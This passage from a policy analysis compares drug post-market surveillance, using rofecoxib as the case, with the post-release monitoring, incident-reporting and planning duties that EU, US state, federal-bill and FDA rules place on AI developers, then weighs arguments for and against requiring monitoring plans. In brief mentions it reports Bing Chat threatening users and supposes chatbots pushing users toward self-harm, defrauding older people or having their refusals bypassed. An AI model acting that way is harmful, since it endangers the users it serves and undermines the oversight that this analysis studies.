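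The new trial might have been less decisive than it looks. If the true relative risk was 1.92, as in APPROVe, and the risk appeared within the first year, the trial would have had nearly a nine in ten chance of detecting the harm. But the relative risk in the pooled trials was 1.43 by 2004. If that was closer to the truth, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting the harm, and a reliable answer would have taken about 35,000 patient-years. A negative result could then have falsely reassured doctors and led regulators to ease the limits. The pooled analysis was probably the most valuable part of the entry, because it needed only data that Merck already held.

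## What AI developers must already do after release

The reconstructed plan for rofecoxib specifies a suspected harm, a study to test for it, a deadline and a response to each result. No general AI law clearly requires all four today, but several require something similar. People who disagree about whether AI companies "already have to monitor" their products are often thinking of different duties.

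Four duties are easy to confuse. In a monitoring plan, a company commits in writing, before release, to which uncertain risks it will study, how, by when, and which findings will trigger which actions. Continuous monitoring, which European law calls post-market monitoring, means collecting and reviewing data while a product is in use, and a company can do it without a plan. Incident reporting means telling an authority about a particular harmful event. A periodic risk report is an updated assessment of a product's dangers, due at set intervals or after certain changes.

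A company can do a lot of monitoring and reporting without committing to answer a particular question. Merck monitored rofecoxib and reported on it, but nothing required the company to find out by any set date whether the drug caused heart attacks.

### Europe's plan for high-risk systems

Article 72 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act comes closest to the drug rules. It applies to "providers", the companies that develop an AI system (or have one developed) and offer it under their own name. It covers only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services. The second is AI that is itself a product requiring an outside safety check under the older product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Software that reads medical scans is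 a typical example of the second group.

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The current wording dates from July 2026.

Paragraph 2 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, record and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data can come from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or from other sources. It must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police and other law enforcement bodies, so providers may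 have little information about some of the systems whose mistakes are most serious.

Paragraph 3 requires a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation, which the provider must complete before the system goes on the market. The original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. Without a binding template, regulators will find it harder to compare plans, and until the guidance appears nobody can be very confident how specific a plan has to be.

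Paragraph 4 lets a provider that already has a monitoring plan under one of the product laws in Section A of Annex I add the AI elements to that plan instead of writing a second one, if the result protects people equally well. Makers of medical devices clearly benefit, because EU device law already requires them to plan their post-market surveillance. Banks and insurers have the same option for certain systems, such as those that score borrowers.

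A provider could probably satisfy Article 72 with a much less detailed plan than a drug company's. Article 72 requires providers to monitor whether a system continues to comply with the Act, while a drug plan starts from what the company does not know. Article 9 does require providers to identify foreseeable risks and reassess them using monitoring data, and a conscientious provider would design its monitoring around those risks. But if a provider suspects that its hiring software undervalues people who took several years off to raise children, neither article clearly requires it to commit to comparing those applicants with others by a set date, or to say in advance that it will suspend the software's ranking if the comparison confirms the problem.

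### When the European duty starts

The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology laws, therefore lists monitoring and incident reporting as binding since 2 August 2026 for products under Section A of Annex I. That follows from a literal reading of the dates.

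It is hard to see what the duty could mean in practice before the other rules start, because the provisions that define a high-risk system and the requirements that Article 72 monitoring is supposed to check have both been postponed. The transitional rule in Article 111 also suggests a later start. If a high-risk system goes on the market before the postponed chapter applies, as every one on sale today did, the Act binds its provider only if the design changes significantly after that date. December 2027 and August 2028 are therefore the more plausible starting dates, though a court or the Commission could still decide otherwise.

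The transitional rule also creates a lasting gap. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the EU market, and it also covers later units of the same design. A company could launch hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without a monitoring plan, as long as it didn't significantly change the design. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Frequent updates may bring many other AI products under the rules sooner, but a provider that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to leave an old design unchanged.

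### Reporting serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 73* covers harm that has already happened. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the incident and its high-risk system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer learning of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if necessary to report quickly.

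The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Before it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules, has seven days to take appropriate measures. Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident happened, but under the Digital Omnibus, some go to the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator. These mainly concern systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they use.

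The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. It had not issued the final version by the summer of 2026, about a year after the deadline, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the amended law.

Incident reports work best when someone can recognise a single event as an incident. A hospital will notice if software misses an obvious bleed on a brain scan and the patient dies. But a rejected job applicant is unlikely to notice that hiring software ranks people like them slightly too low, just as few doctors would have blamed rofecoxib for one heart attack in an older patient. Infringements of fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so the law covers this kind of discrimination, but someone has to compare many cases before anyone can report it.

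### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Most public argument about AI safety concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, but Article 72 does not cover these models as such. The Act has separate rules for those with "systemic risk", whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

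artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties for providers of these models. They must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from its use. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and they must protect the model against theft and other security threats. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models released before then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could begin enforcing them only in August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

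Article 55 does not mention a monitoring plan. A provider can hardly assess risks from use without monitoring use, but the article does not specify how or how often to do so. The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Providers can sign the code to help demonstrate compliance, though signing does not create a legal presumption that they have complied. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

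A signatory must write a general safety framework. It must also write a Model Report for each model and normally submit it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the company's judgement that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Requiring companies to set out these conditions is the closest current AI rules come to the triggers in the rofecoxib reconstruction.

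Suppose a developer accepts the risk that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because the model reliably refuses such requests. It might list the discovery of a dependable way around the refusals as a condition that would undermine this judgement. If testers later found such a way, the developer would have to update its report. If it could no longer call the risk acceptable, it would have to add protections and, if necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

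Measure 3.5 of the code also requires continuous monitoring. The company must gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. The European Commission lists eleven possible methods, including feedback from users, rewards for finding faults, searches of public forums and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. The company must take the list into account but need not use every method.

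Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, to the version with the fewest safety measures, and to any written reasoning the model produces. The company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Nobody outside Merck had comparable access in 2001, when six of its rofecoxib trials were unpublished.

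The code does not require companies to study each uncertain risk by a set date. Some testing does follow a schedule, because the framework must describe "trigger points" for lighter tests, which the company can define by time, computing power, number of users or similar measures. For its most capable models, the company must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and means of acting have not changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month. The exemption for unchanged models is awkward, because people can learn that a product is dangerous even if the product stays the same, as happened with rofecoxib. The company would still have to update the report if new evidence undermined its case, but it would need to have looked for that evidence.

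Deadlines for reporting incidents are firmer. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The European Commission justifies preparing in advance by pointing out that the information needed to explain an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices the harm.

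### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but three states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

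These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. SB 53 does not require them to monitor particular uncertain risks after release. But because developers must follow their own frameworks, one that promises in its framework to run a certain study can be penalized up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A company can avoid this obligation by leaving such promises out of its framework.

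California requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers extreme events, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Bad medical advice from a chatbot would not normally qualify, even if following it killed someone. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. These summaries do not cover what customers do with a released model.

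*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check what they say. This resembles early drug risk management, when European law required companies to describe their arrangements but did not clearly require them to carry out those arrangements. California's law is already stricter about this, though it requires less detail about what remains unknown.

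New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with changes that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting among the Act's main duties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

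Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, adds a requirement that an independent third party audit developers' safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that no other US jurisdiction required this at the time. An auditor can check whether a company did the monitoring it promised, though this is much less valuable if the promises are vague.

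### Bills before Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a single national standard with duties that increase with the developer's size. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

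Large developers would have to publish a framework within a year of the bill becoming law, or within 90 days of growing large enough to qualify. They would also have to undergo an independent audit every year and post a report whenever they deployed a new or substantially changed frontier model. According to PolicyRisk's summary of these provisions, the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.

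The largest developers would face ongoing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", which would judge whether their frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to BillTrack50, the bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers about risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It could therefore displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have just enacted.

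Ongoing assessment by a licensed outsider would be a real addition to American law. But the outsider would assess whether the company's framework is adequate, and a framework can be adequate on paper even when nobody has studied an important question about a particular model.

### AI in medical devices

The US FDA regulates AI-enabled medical devices as well as drugs, but device manufacturers have no general duty to check whether their software remains accurate as hospitals, scanners and patients change. Most of these devices, such as software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, reach the market through clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Afterwards the manufacturer must handle complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days.

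In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies applying to sell an AI device describe how they will monitor its performance. Companies can also propose a predetermined change control plan, which lets them make specified updates later without a new application. The plan commits the company in advance to how it will change and test the software, but it need not address uncertain harms from the version already in use.

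The FDA can go further. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows it to order surveillance of a moderate- or high-risk device if, for example, failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences or many children will use the device. The manufacturer then has 30 days to submit a plan for approval and must normally begin the surveillance within 15 months of the order. For the riskiest devices, which need full approval, the agency can make a later study a condition of sale. These powers work much like a postmarketing requirement for a drug, in that someone at the FDA has to identify the question first.

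### Who has no duty to plan

The table sorts these rules by whether they require a plan before release. "In part" means that a company must commit to some parts of a plan, such as the conditions under which it would reopen its risk assessment.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Plan fixed in advance? | Other duties after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, in general terms | Continuous monitoring; incident reports |
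| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No | Risk assessment; incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | 2 August 2025, with the Article 55 duties | In part | Continuous monitoring; incident reports; periodic risk reports |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | 1 January 2026 | No | Incident reports; periodic reports on internal use |
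| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | No | Incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Signed 6 July 2026 | No | Independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | Not law | No | Audits; incident reports; ongoing assessments for the largest |
| FDA device rules | Makers of AI-enabled medical devices | In force | Only if the FDA requires one | Incident reports |

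A developer that releases a frontier model in the United States has no statutory duty to say beforehand which uncertain harms it will study and by when. Neither does an American company selling an FDA-cleared AI medical device, unless the FDA has required surveillance. In the EU, the AI Act does not require a monitoring plan from providers of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level, or of ordinary chatbots, companion apps and other systems outside the high-risk categories. High-risk systems that reach the market before the new rules start can also stay exempt as long as their designs stay substantially the same.

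Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have no separate planning duty either. Article 55 applies if such a model poses systemic risk, but its developer may see little of how people use the downloaded copies.

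## The case for requiring monitoring plans

Several authors have supplied parts of the argument for requiring monitoring plans, though most of them were arguing for something slightly different. Put together, it goes as follows:

1. Some harms from an AI system depend on how people use it, so nobody can measure them before release.
2. The developer and its business customers hold most of the data needed to study these harms, and they have reasons not to look.
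3. A company finds it harder to drop a question once it has promised in writing, before release, to answer it by a certain date.
4. Too few companies will make such promises voluntarily.

Therefore the law should require a developer to file a monitoring plan when it releases a system.

### Harms that appear only in use

A developer can test before release whether a model passes an exam or refuses to help build a weapon, but it is much harder to test what happens when people confide in a chatbot every night for a year. An AI system may also behave differently once someone connects it to a web browser or another AI system, as Stein and Dunlop pointed out in *Safe beyond sale* (2024), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

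A trial release to volunteers would catch some of this, but like a drug trial, it could miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot pushes one user in 50,000 towards self-harm. A trial with 5,000 volunteers would have about a 90% chance of including no cases, yet the chatbot would harm 2,000 people once it had 100 million users.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) similarly recommends continuous monitoring of medical AI to catch severe failures and changes in a system's behaviour, much as hospitals routinely check their imaging equipment. It also warns that organisations often cannot combine their data, so each may see only part of a problem.

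### Who holds the information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sets out what governments would need to know and whom they could ask. It divides the information into three kinds, held by different organisations. A "host" is the company whose computers run the model, which may be the developer or a cloud provider such as Microsoft. An application developer builds a product on top of the model, as the language-learning company Duolingo did with GPT-4.

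| Information | Who usually has it | What governments could request | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration: which products and industries use a model | Hosts | Number of users; use by industry and region | Competitors could learn where the gaps in the market are |
| Use: what people do with a product | Application developers; hosts also process this data | How often people use it for purposes such as therapy or screening CVs; how often it uses other software; chat logs shared with consent | Loss of privacy; people who agree to share may not be typical |
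| Incidents and impacts: what happens to people and society | Affected people and outside observers; companies know about detected misuse | Incident reports; numbers of refused requests and closed accounts | It is hard to define an AI incident; a company that must report misuse has a reason to detect less of it |

Stein and colleagues want governments to link these kinds of information to each other and to decisions about reducing risk. For example, hiring software might discriminate. Integration data might show that hundreds of employers depend on the same model. Data on use would show which of them let it rank applicants, and data on impacts would show who got interviews. A regulator with only one of these kinds of data could easily miss that a single fault was affecting applicants across an industry.

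Governments could start by asking companies to share information voluntarily, but the companies most willing to answer may not be the ones that most need monitoring. Stein and colleagues therefore think governments may need legal powers to obtain critical safety information. They point to Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to supply specific data. Stein and Dunlop say more directly that governments should compel monitoring and reporting, and require companies to give outside assessors and vetted researchers access.

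Privacy is the most serious difficulty with this proposal. Stein and Dunlop accept that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. Most of the data in the table are totals that need not identify anyone, and Stein and Dunlop mention the option of restricting closer monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Open-weight models would remain largely unmonitored.

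The proposal mainly covers what governments should collect and does not require each developer to say which harms it is unsure about. A regulator could receive everything in the table without anyone checking whether a hiring system marks down people who took time off to raise children. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) came closer to drug regulation by recommending that regulators have strong powers to require developers and deployers to generate evidence. Someone at the regulator would still have to think of the question, though, as with the FDA's postmarketing requirement. A monitoring plan would require the developer, which usually knows the system best, to think of it first.

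### Why companies may not look

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA's role in producing information is at least as valuable as its role in keeping dangerous drugs off the market. Companies study their drugs thoroughly because they cannot sell them otherwise, and over time this has taught doctors and researchers a great deal about how drugs work. The institute, an American policy research group, thinks AI rules should have the same effect, because the leading AI companies have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency.

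Amy Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, makes the economic argument in *Dangerous Times* (2018). A company with a patent profits from good news about its drug because nobody else can sell it, and bad news reduces its sales. Rivals have little reason to pay for a study that might produce bad news, since every competing firm would share the benefit. An unregulated market therefore produces too little evidence of harm.

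Antidepressant trials show how large the distortion can be. In a comparison that Kapczynski cites, 48 of 51 published trials (94%) appeared to favour the drug. The FDA had all 74 trials and judged only 38 (51%) positive.

Kapczynski also uses rofecoxib as an example of a company designing trials to avoid learning about a deadly side effect. The evidence given is that none of Merck's studies for approval was designed to measure heart risk, which doesn't show that Merck avoided the question deliberately. But the argument doesn't depend on bad intent, because a company that puts its research money where it expects a return will also tend not to study such risks.

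AI companies seem to have similar incentives. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Such a report could have helped other developers, but it would mainly have brought Microsoft more bad publicity. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, found information about models after release to be among the weakest areas. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes what outsiders can see of the real effects of AI systems as "negligible", because companies hold the records of how their systems behave in use.

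The comparison with the FDA also suggests that the duty should begin before release. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* explains that the agency has most power before a drug goes on sale, when the company still needs its permission, and much less afterwards. AI developers generally need no such permission, so a law on monitoring plans would have to give the regulator some of this power, for example by making it illegal to release a system without filing a plan. Even then, a regulator that could only receive plans would have less power than the FDA, which can refuse approval.

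### Why the question should come first

If a company has promised a study's results by June, outsiders can ask for them in July, but they have no way to notice that a study is missing if the company never proposed it. A public commitment also makes it harder to change the rules after seeing the data. If the VIGOR paper's cut-off date for heart attacks had been published at the start of the trial, readers could have judged whether it was sensible.

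Another reason to choose questions early is that companies delete data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while people are using them, reports that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. That is good for privacy, but such logs are too short-lived for studying whether people become dependent on a chatbot over a year. A developer that planned such a study before release could recruit volunteers, ask their permission to keep the necessary records, and measure how they were doing before they started using the product. Much of this information would be impossible to reconstruct later.

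Some evidence also supports deciding on the response in advance. Stein and colleagues cite reviews suggesting that incident reporting in hospitals works best when it is linked to standard corrective actions. This support is indirect, because correcting a known type of error in a hospital is easier than deciding, as a developer, what to do about an unfamiliar harm.

Kapczynski offers a more direct example from rofecoxib. Merck had to run new studies when it sought approval for another use of the drug, and during that process a safety board recommended a plan for analysing serious heart problems. Kapczynski credits FDA oversight with producing the key evidence. This is partly right, but the recommendation came from the safety board, and Merck was already collecting heart attack cases. The example does show that a company can collect such cases for some time before anyone insists on a plan to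 analyse them.

### Two designs based on drug surveillance

Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest how AI monitoring might borrow from drug monitoring. One, by Ansari, is mainly about what AI systems can do once people are using them. Most thresholds in AI law depend on the computing power used to train a model, but a model can become more capable after training if it spends longer on each problem or works as an agent with access to other software. Ansari therefore thinks regulators should monitor AI systems in use, as drug regulators do with drugs, and look especially for rare, severe problems among many minor ones.

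Ansari also suggests that the regulator could run the reporting system, as the FDA and the European Medicines Agency do for suspected side effects. This adds a safeguard that is missing when the company gathers the reports and decides which ones matter, but only a partial one, because drug regulators still get many of their reports through the companies.

The survey covers 20 technical methods of monitoring, checking and controlling AI systems, and finds that major companies already run the basic technology for 15 of them. For example, developers count each customer's use for billing and trace requests to catch abuse. These existing systems weaken the objection that monitoring would require entirely new ones. But Ansari rates none of the methods as adequate against a government that runs a model on its own computers and wants to evade control.

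Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers usually test AI systems with a healthy adult user in mind, and so overlook risks to children, teenagers and older people. They propose that independent bodies monitor each age group against its own baseline. Longer conversations, for example, might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among teenagers.

Separate baselines matter because a large change in a small group may barely move the overall average. Suppose teenagers make up 5% of a chatbot's users and everyone's sessions average 30 minutes. If teenagers' sessions double to an hour while everyone else's stay the same, the overall average rises by only a minute and a half, which a company watching only that average would probably attribute to chance.

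Williams and Scurrell would also send findings to regulators based on how severe the harm is, rather than waiting for a certain number of reports. One case in which a chatbot persuaded a confused older person to give away their savings could trigger action, while thousands of trivial errors might not. This suits rare and serious harms, but a single case is weak evidence about cause, so a regulator would have to accept some false alarms. The system would also need to know or estimate users' ages, which creates a privacy problem.

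Their proposal includes something close to a monitoring plan. Each combination of age group and type of risk should have a chosen test, a baseline and a threshold for action, and an outsider could count how many have all three. They also want enforceable reporting duties in place before release.

Neither paper tests whether its proposed design finds harm sooner than current practice. Ansari's ratings are one author's judgements, and a second person checked only seven of the 20. Williams and Scurrell say their categories still need validation, and that researchers have yet to measure how much more outside evaluation would detect.

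### Why incident reports are not enough

Most of these authors support incident reporting but think it leaves too much out. Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories and volunteers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that nobody has to contribute to them and that they do not work together well. Laws like California's can make reporting mandatory for the incidents they cover, but other problems would remain.

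Incident counts are a poor measure of risk without data on how many people used the systems. Williams and Scurrell cite figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that recorded AI incidents rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and they take this as a sign that safety work is falling behind. They may be right, but AI use and press interest in AI failures also grew quickly over those years, so the risk per user could have risen or fallen. This is partly why Stein and colleagues want incident data linked to usage data.

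Other harms never produce an incident that anyone would report. A student who relies on a chatbot may gradually learn less, and a lonely person who relies on one may gradually see friends less often. As with rofecoxib, only a comparison between groups would reveal the harm.

### Do lawsuits and reputation already do the job?

One objection to requiring monitoring plans is that companies already have good reasons to monitor their products. A company that harms its customers can expect lawsuits and bad publicity, so it would want to find faults before they are reported in the press.

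Kapczynski replies that lawsuits come after the harm and depend on evidence that the company may never have produced. Merck's settlement came too late to protect anyone who took rofecoxib. A person also cannot easily prove that a product injured them if nobody has studied whether it causes such injuries. Kapczynski cites the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, who observed that a company might reduce its liability by remaining ignorant of its product's effects. The AI Now Institute adds that the cause of a harm from AI is especially hard to prove when several companies contributed to the product, and that large technology firms often treat fines as an ordinary business cost.

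This reply is convincing for harms that look like ordinary bad luck, such as a rejected job application, but less so for failures that users can see and share, such as Bing Chat's threats, which Microsoft addressed without waiting for a law. Concern for its reputation can lead a company to fix a visible fault, but it gives the company much less reason to search for a hidden one, particularly if competitors aren't searching either.

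Evidence from medical AI suggests that when companies are left to decide, liability and reputation rarely lead them to commit to monitoring in advance. Williams and Scurrell cite research finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, although their makers can face lawsuits if patients are harmed. Some makers of the other tools may monitor their products without a formal plan.

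Some opponents of regulation want stronger evidence of harm before governments impose new duties. Casper and colleagues answer that this demand can become circular, because without such duties companies may never produce the evidence. They distinguish rules that restrict what companies can do from rules that help people find out about risks, and they place mandatory reports on monitoring after release in the second group. This distinction is useful but does not justify every duty that might produce information. A plan to study a specific suspected harm with data the company already holds needs much less justification than one that requires years of new research on every minor product.

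## The case against a general requirement

Several prominent critics of AI regulation accept that someone should monitor how AI systems perform after release. They object to a broad legal duty to do so because it might be expensive, would cover many harmless products and would require companies to examine large numbers of private conversations. Such a duty could also discourage companies from recording any harm they find.

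### Delay and the "FDA for AI"

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was considering letting companies release advanced AI models only after proving them safe, as with drugs. Neil Chilson, a lawyer who works on technology policy, replied in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) that such a rule would lead to deaths. The public blames the FDA when it approves a dangerous drug, but when it delays a good one, hardly anyone connects the delay to the deaths of people the drug might have saved. Officials therefore tend to be too cautious.

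Chilson's main example is propranolol, a beta blocker. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and by Chilson's account didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Chilson cites estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. Chilson thinks delaying an AI model could do wider damage, because people use the same model to read scans, find security flaws and develop drugs.

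Chilson also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a typical drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model may stay in use. The comparison exaggerates the delay that regulators cause, since most of a drug's development time goes to laboratory research and trials. But a few months' delay matters more for a product with such a short life.

The White House soon distanced itself from Hassett's idea. Its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the *Financial Times* in July that "there will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The matter was less settled than this suggested, because weeks earlier the government had forced the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of its Mythos model. Two weeks after the interview, the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan for an industry-funded regulator,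 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). The draft executive order for the regulator then stalled, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Most of these arguments apply to approval before release, not to monitoring afterwards. If a company can release its model as soon as it files a monitoring plan, the plan causes little delay. Requiring a regulator to approve the plan first would delay the release, so lawmakers would have to choose between a faster release and a stronger check on weak plans.

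The pace of AI development partly supports monitoring. At a G20 meeting in September, David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that companies release new models every two months, too fast for an approval system. The Council on Foreign Relations says that a one-off certificate is unreliable for a system that keeps changing. Continued monitoring would avoid that problem. But a year-long study could finish after its model had left the market, so a plan would have to track a suspected harm across versions.

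Sacks also said that governments could regulate products once they better understood the effects, and could consider transparency rules, disclosures and audits, according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026). This position is easier to reconcile with a monitoring duty than with having none, because someone has to produce that understanding. Another official took a harder line, saying that Washington would press other G20 members not to create any new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

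A duty to monitor does not necessarily require a new government agency. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) warns that a new federal regulator would answer to the president. He would instead have an independent body write standards and outside auditors check that companies follow them, as in accounting. Many companies already have internal procedures. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, but Gadinis points out that nobody independent checks such processes.

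Chilson's free speech argument applies only partly to monitoring. Requiring official approval for a system that produces speech may amount to censorship in advance, which the US Constitution rarely allows. A filing requirement compels companies to make statements, but it does not stop anyone from publishing. A law that required facts about safety studies would probably be easier to defend than one that required companies to publish opinions about their models' effects on society. Chilson's complaint about paperwork applies fully to monitoring, especially for small companies.

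### Monitoring only where there is a specific concern

Even a cheap plan is wasteful if the product is harmless. Coleman and Pencina (2025) make this argument about medical AI in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, published by the Paragon Health Institute, an American health policy group. They propose adding voluntary monitoring only for devices that give objective grounds for concern about the consistency of their output, such as a program that reads the same mammogram twice and finds a tumour only once.

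Coleman and Pencina would first set aside devices that pose little risk to patients, leaving them to hospitals' existing safety reporting. They would then examine six attributes of each remaining device.

| Attribute | What raises concern |
|---|---|
| Type of model | It changes with use or involves randomness |
| Training dataset | It keeps growing after release |
| Synthetic data | The developer trained the model partly on AI-generated data |
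| Match with patients | The training data do not resemble the patients who will use the device |
| Prompts | A language model accepts complicated or ambiguous requests |
| Structure | The design can produce different outputs from the same input |

A single warning sign can justify monitoring, and the type of problem determines the method. If a device keeps learning from new data but is not random by design, the manufacturer reruns the tests it submitted to the FDA at one, three, six and twelve months after a hospital starts using the device, and then every year. This costs little because the manufacturer already has the test cases and the correct answers.

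If the design itself makes answers vary, hospitals track errors on real patients, including false alarms and missed diagnoses. They share totals through a registry, which helps the manufacturer see whether a problem affects one hospital or many. Hospitals and manufacturers would review worrying trends before deciding what to send the FDA. That would spare the agency some unfounded reports, but it would let a manufacturer influence which problems the agency hears about.

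These criteria would be poor at catching a harm like rofecoxib's, which did not depend on the drug behaving inconsistently. Software that always underestimates women's risk of heart disease is also consistent. Checking the attribute about matching patients might reveal the problem, but rerunning the original tests would not if those tests had missed it the first time. The original tests also would not reveal a loss of accuracy caused by a hospital's new scanner unless the hospital added its own cases, as Coleman and Pencina allow.

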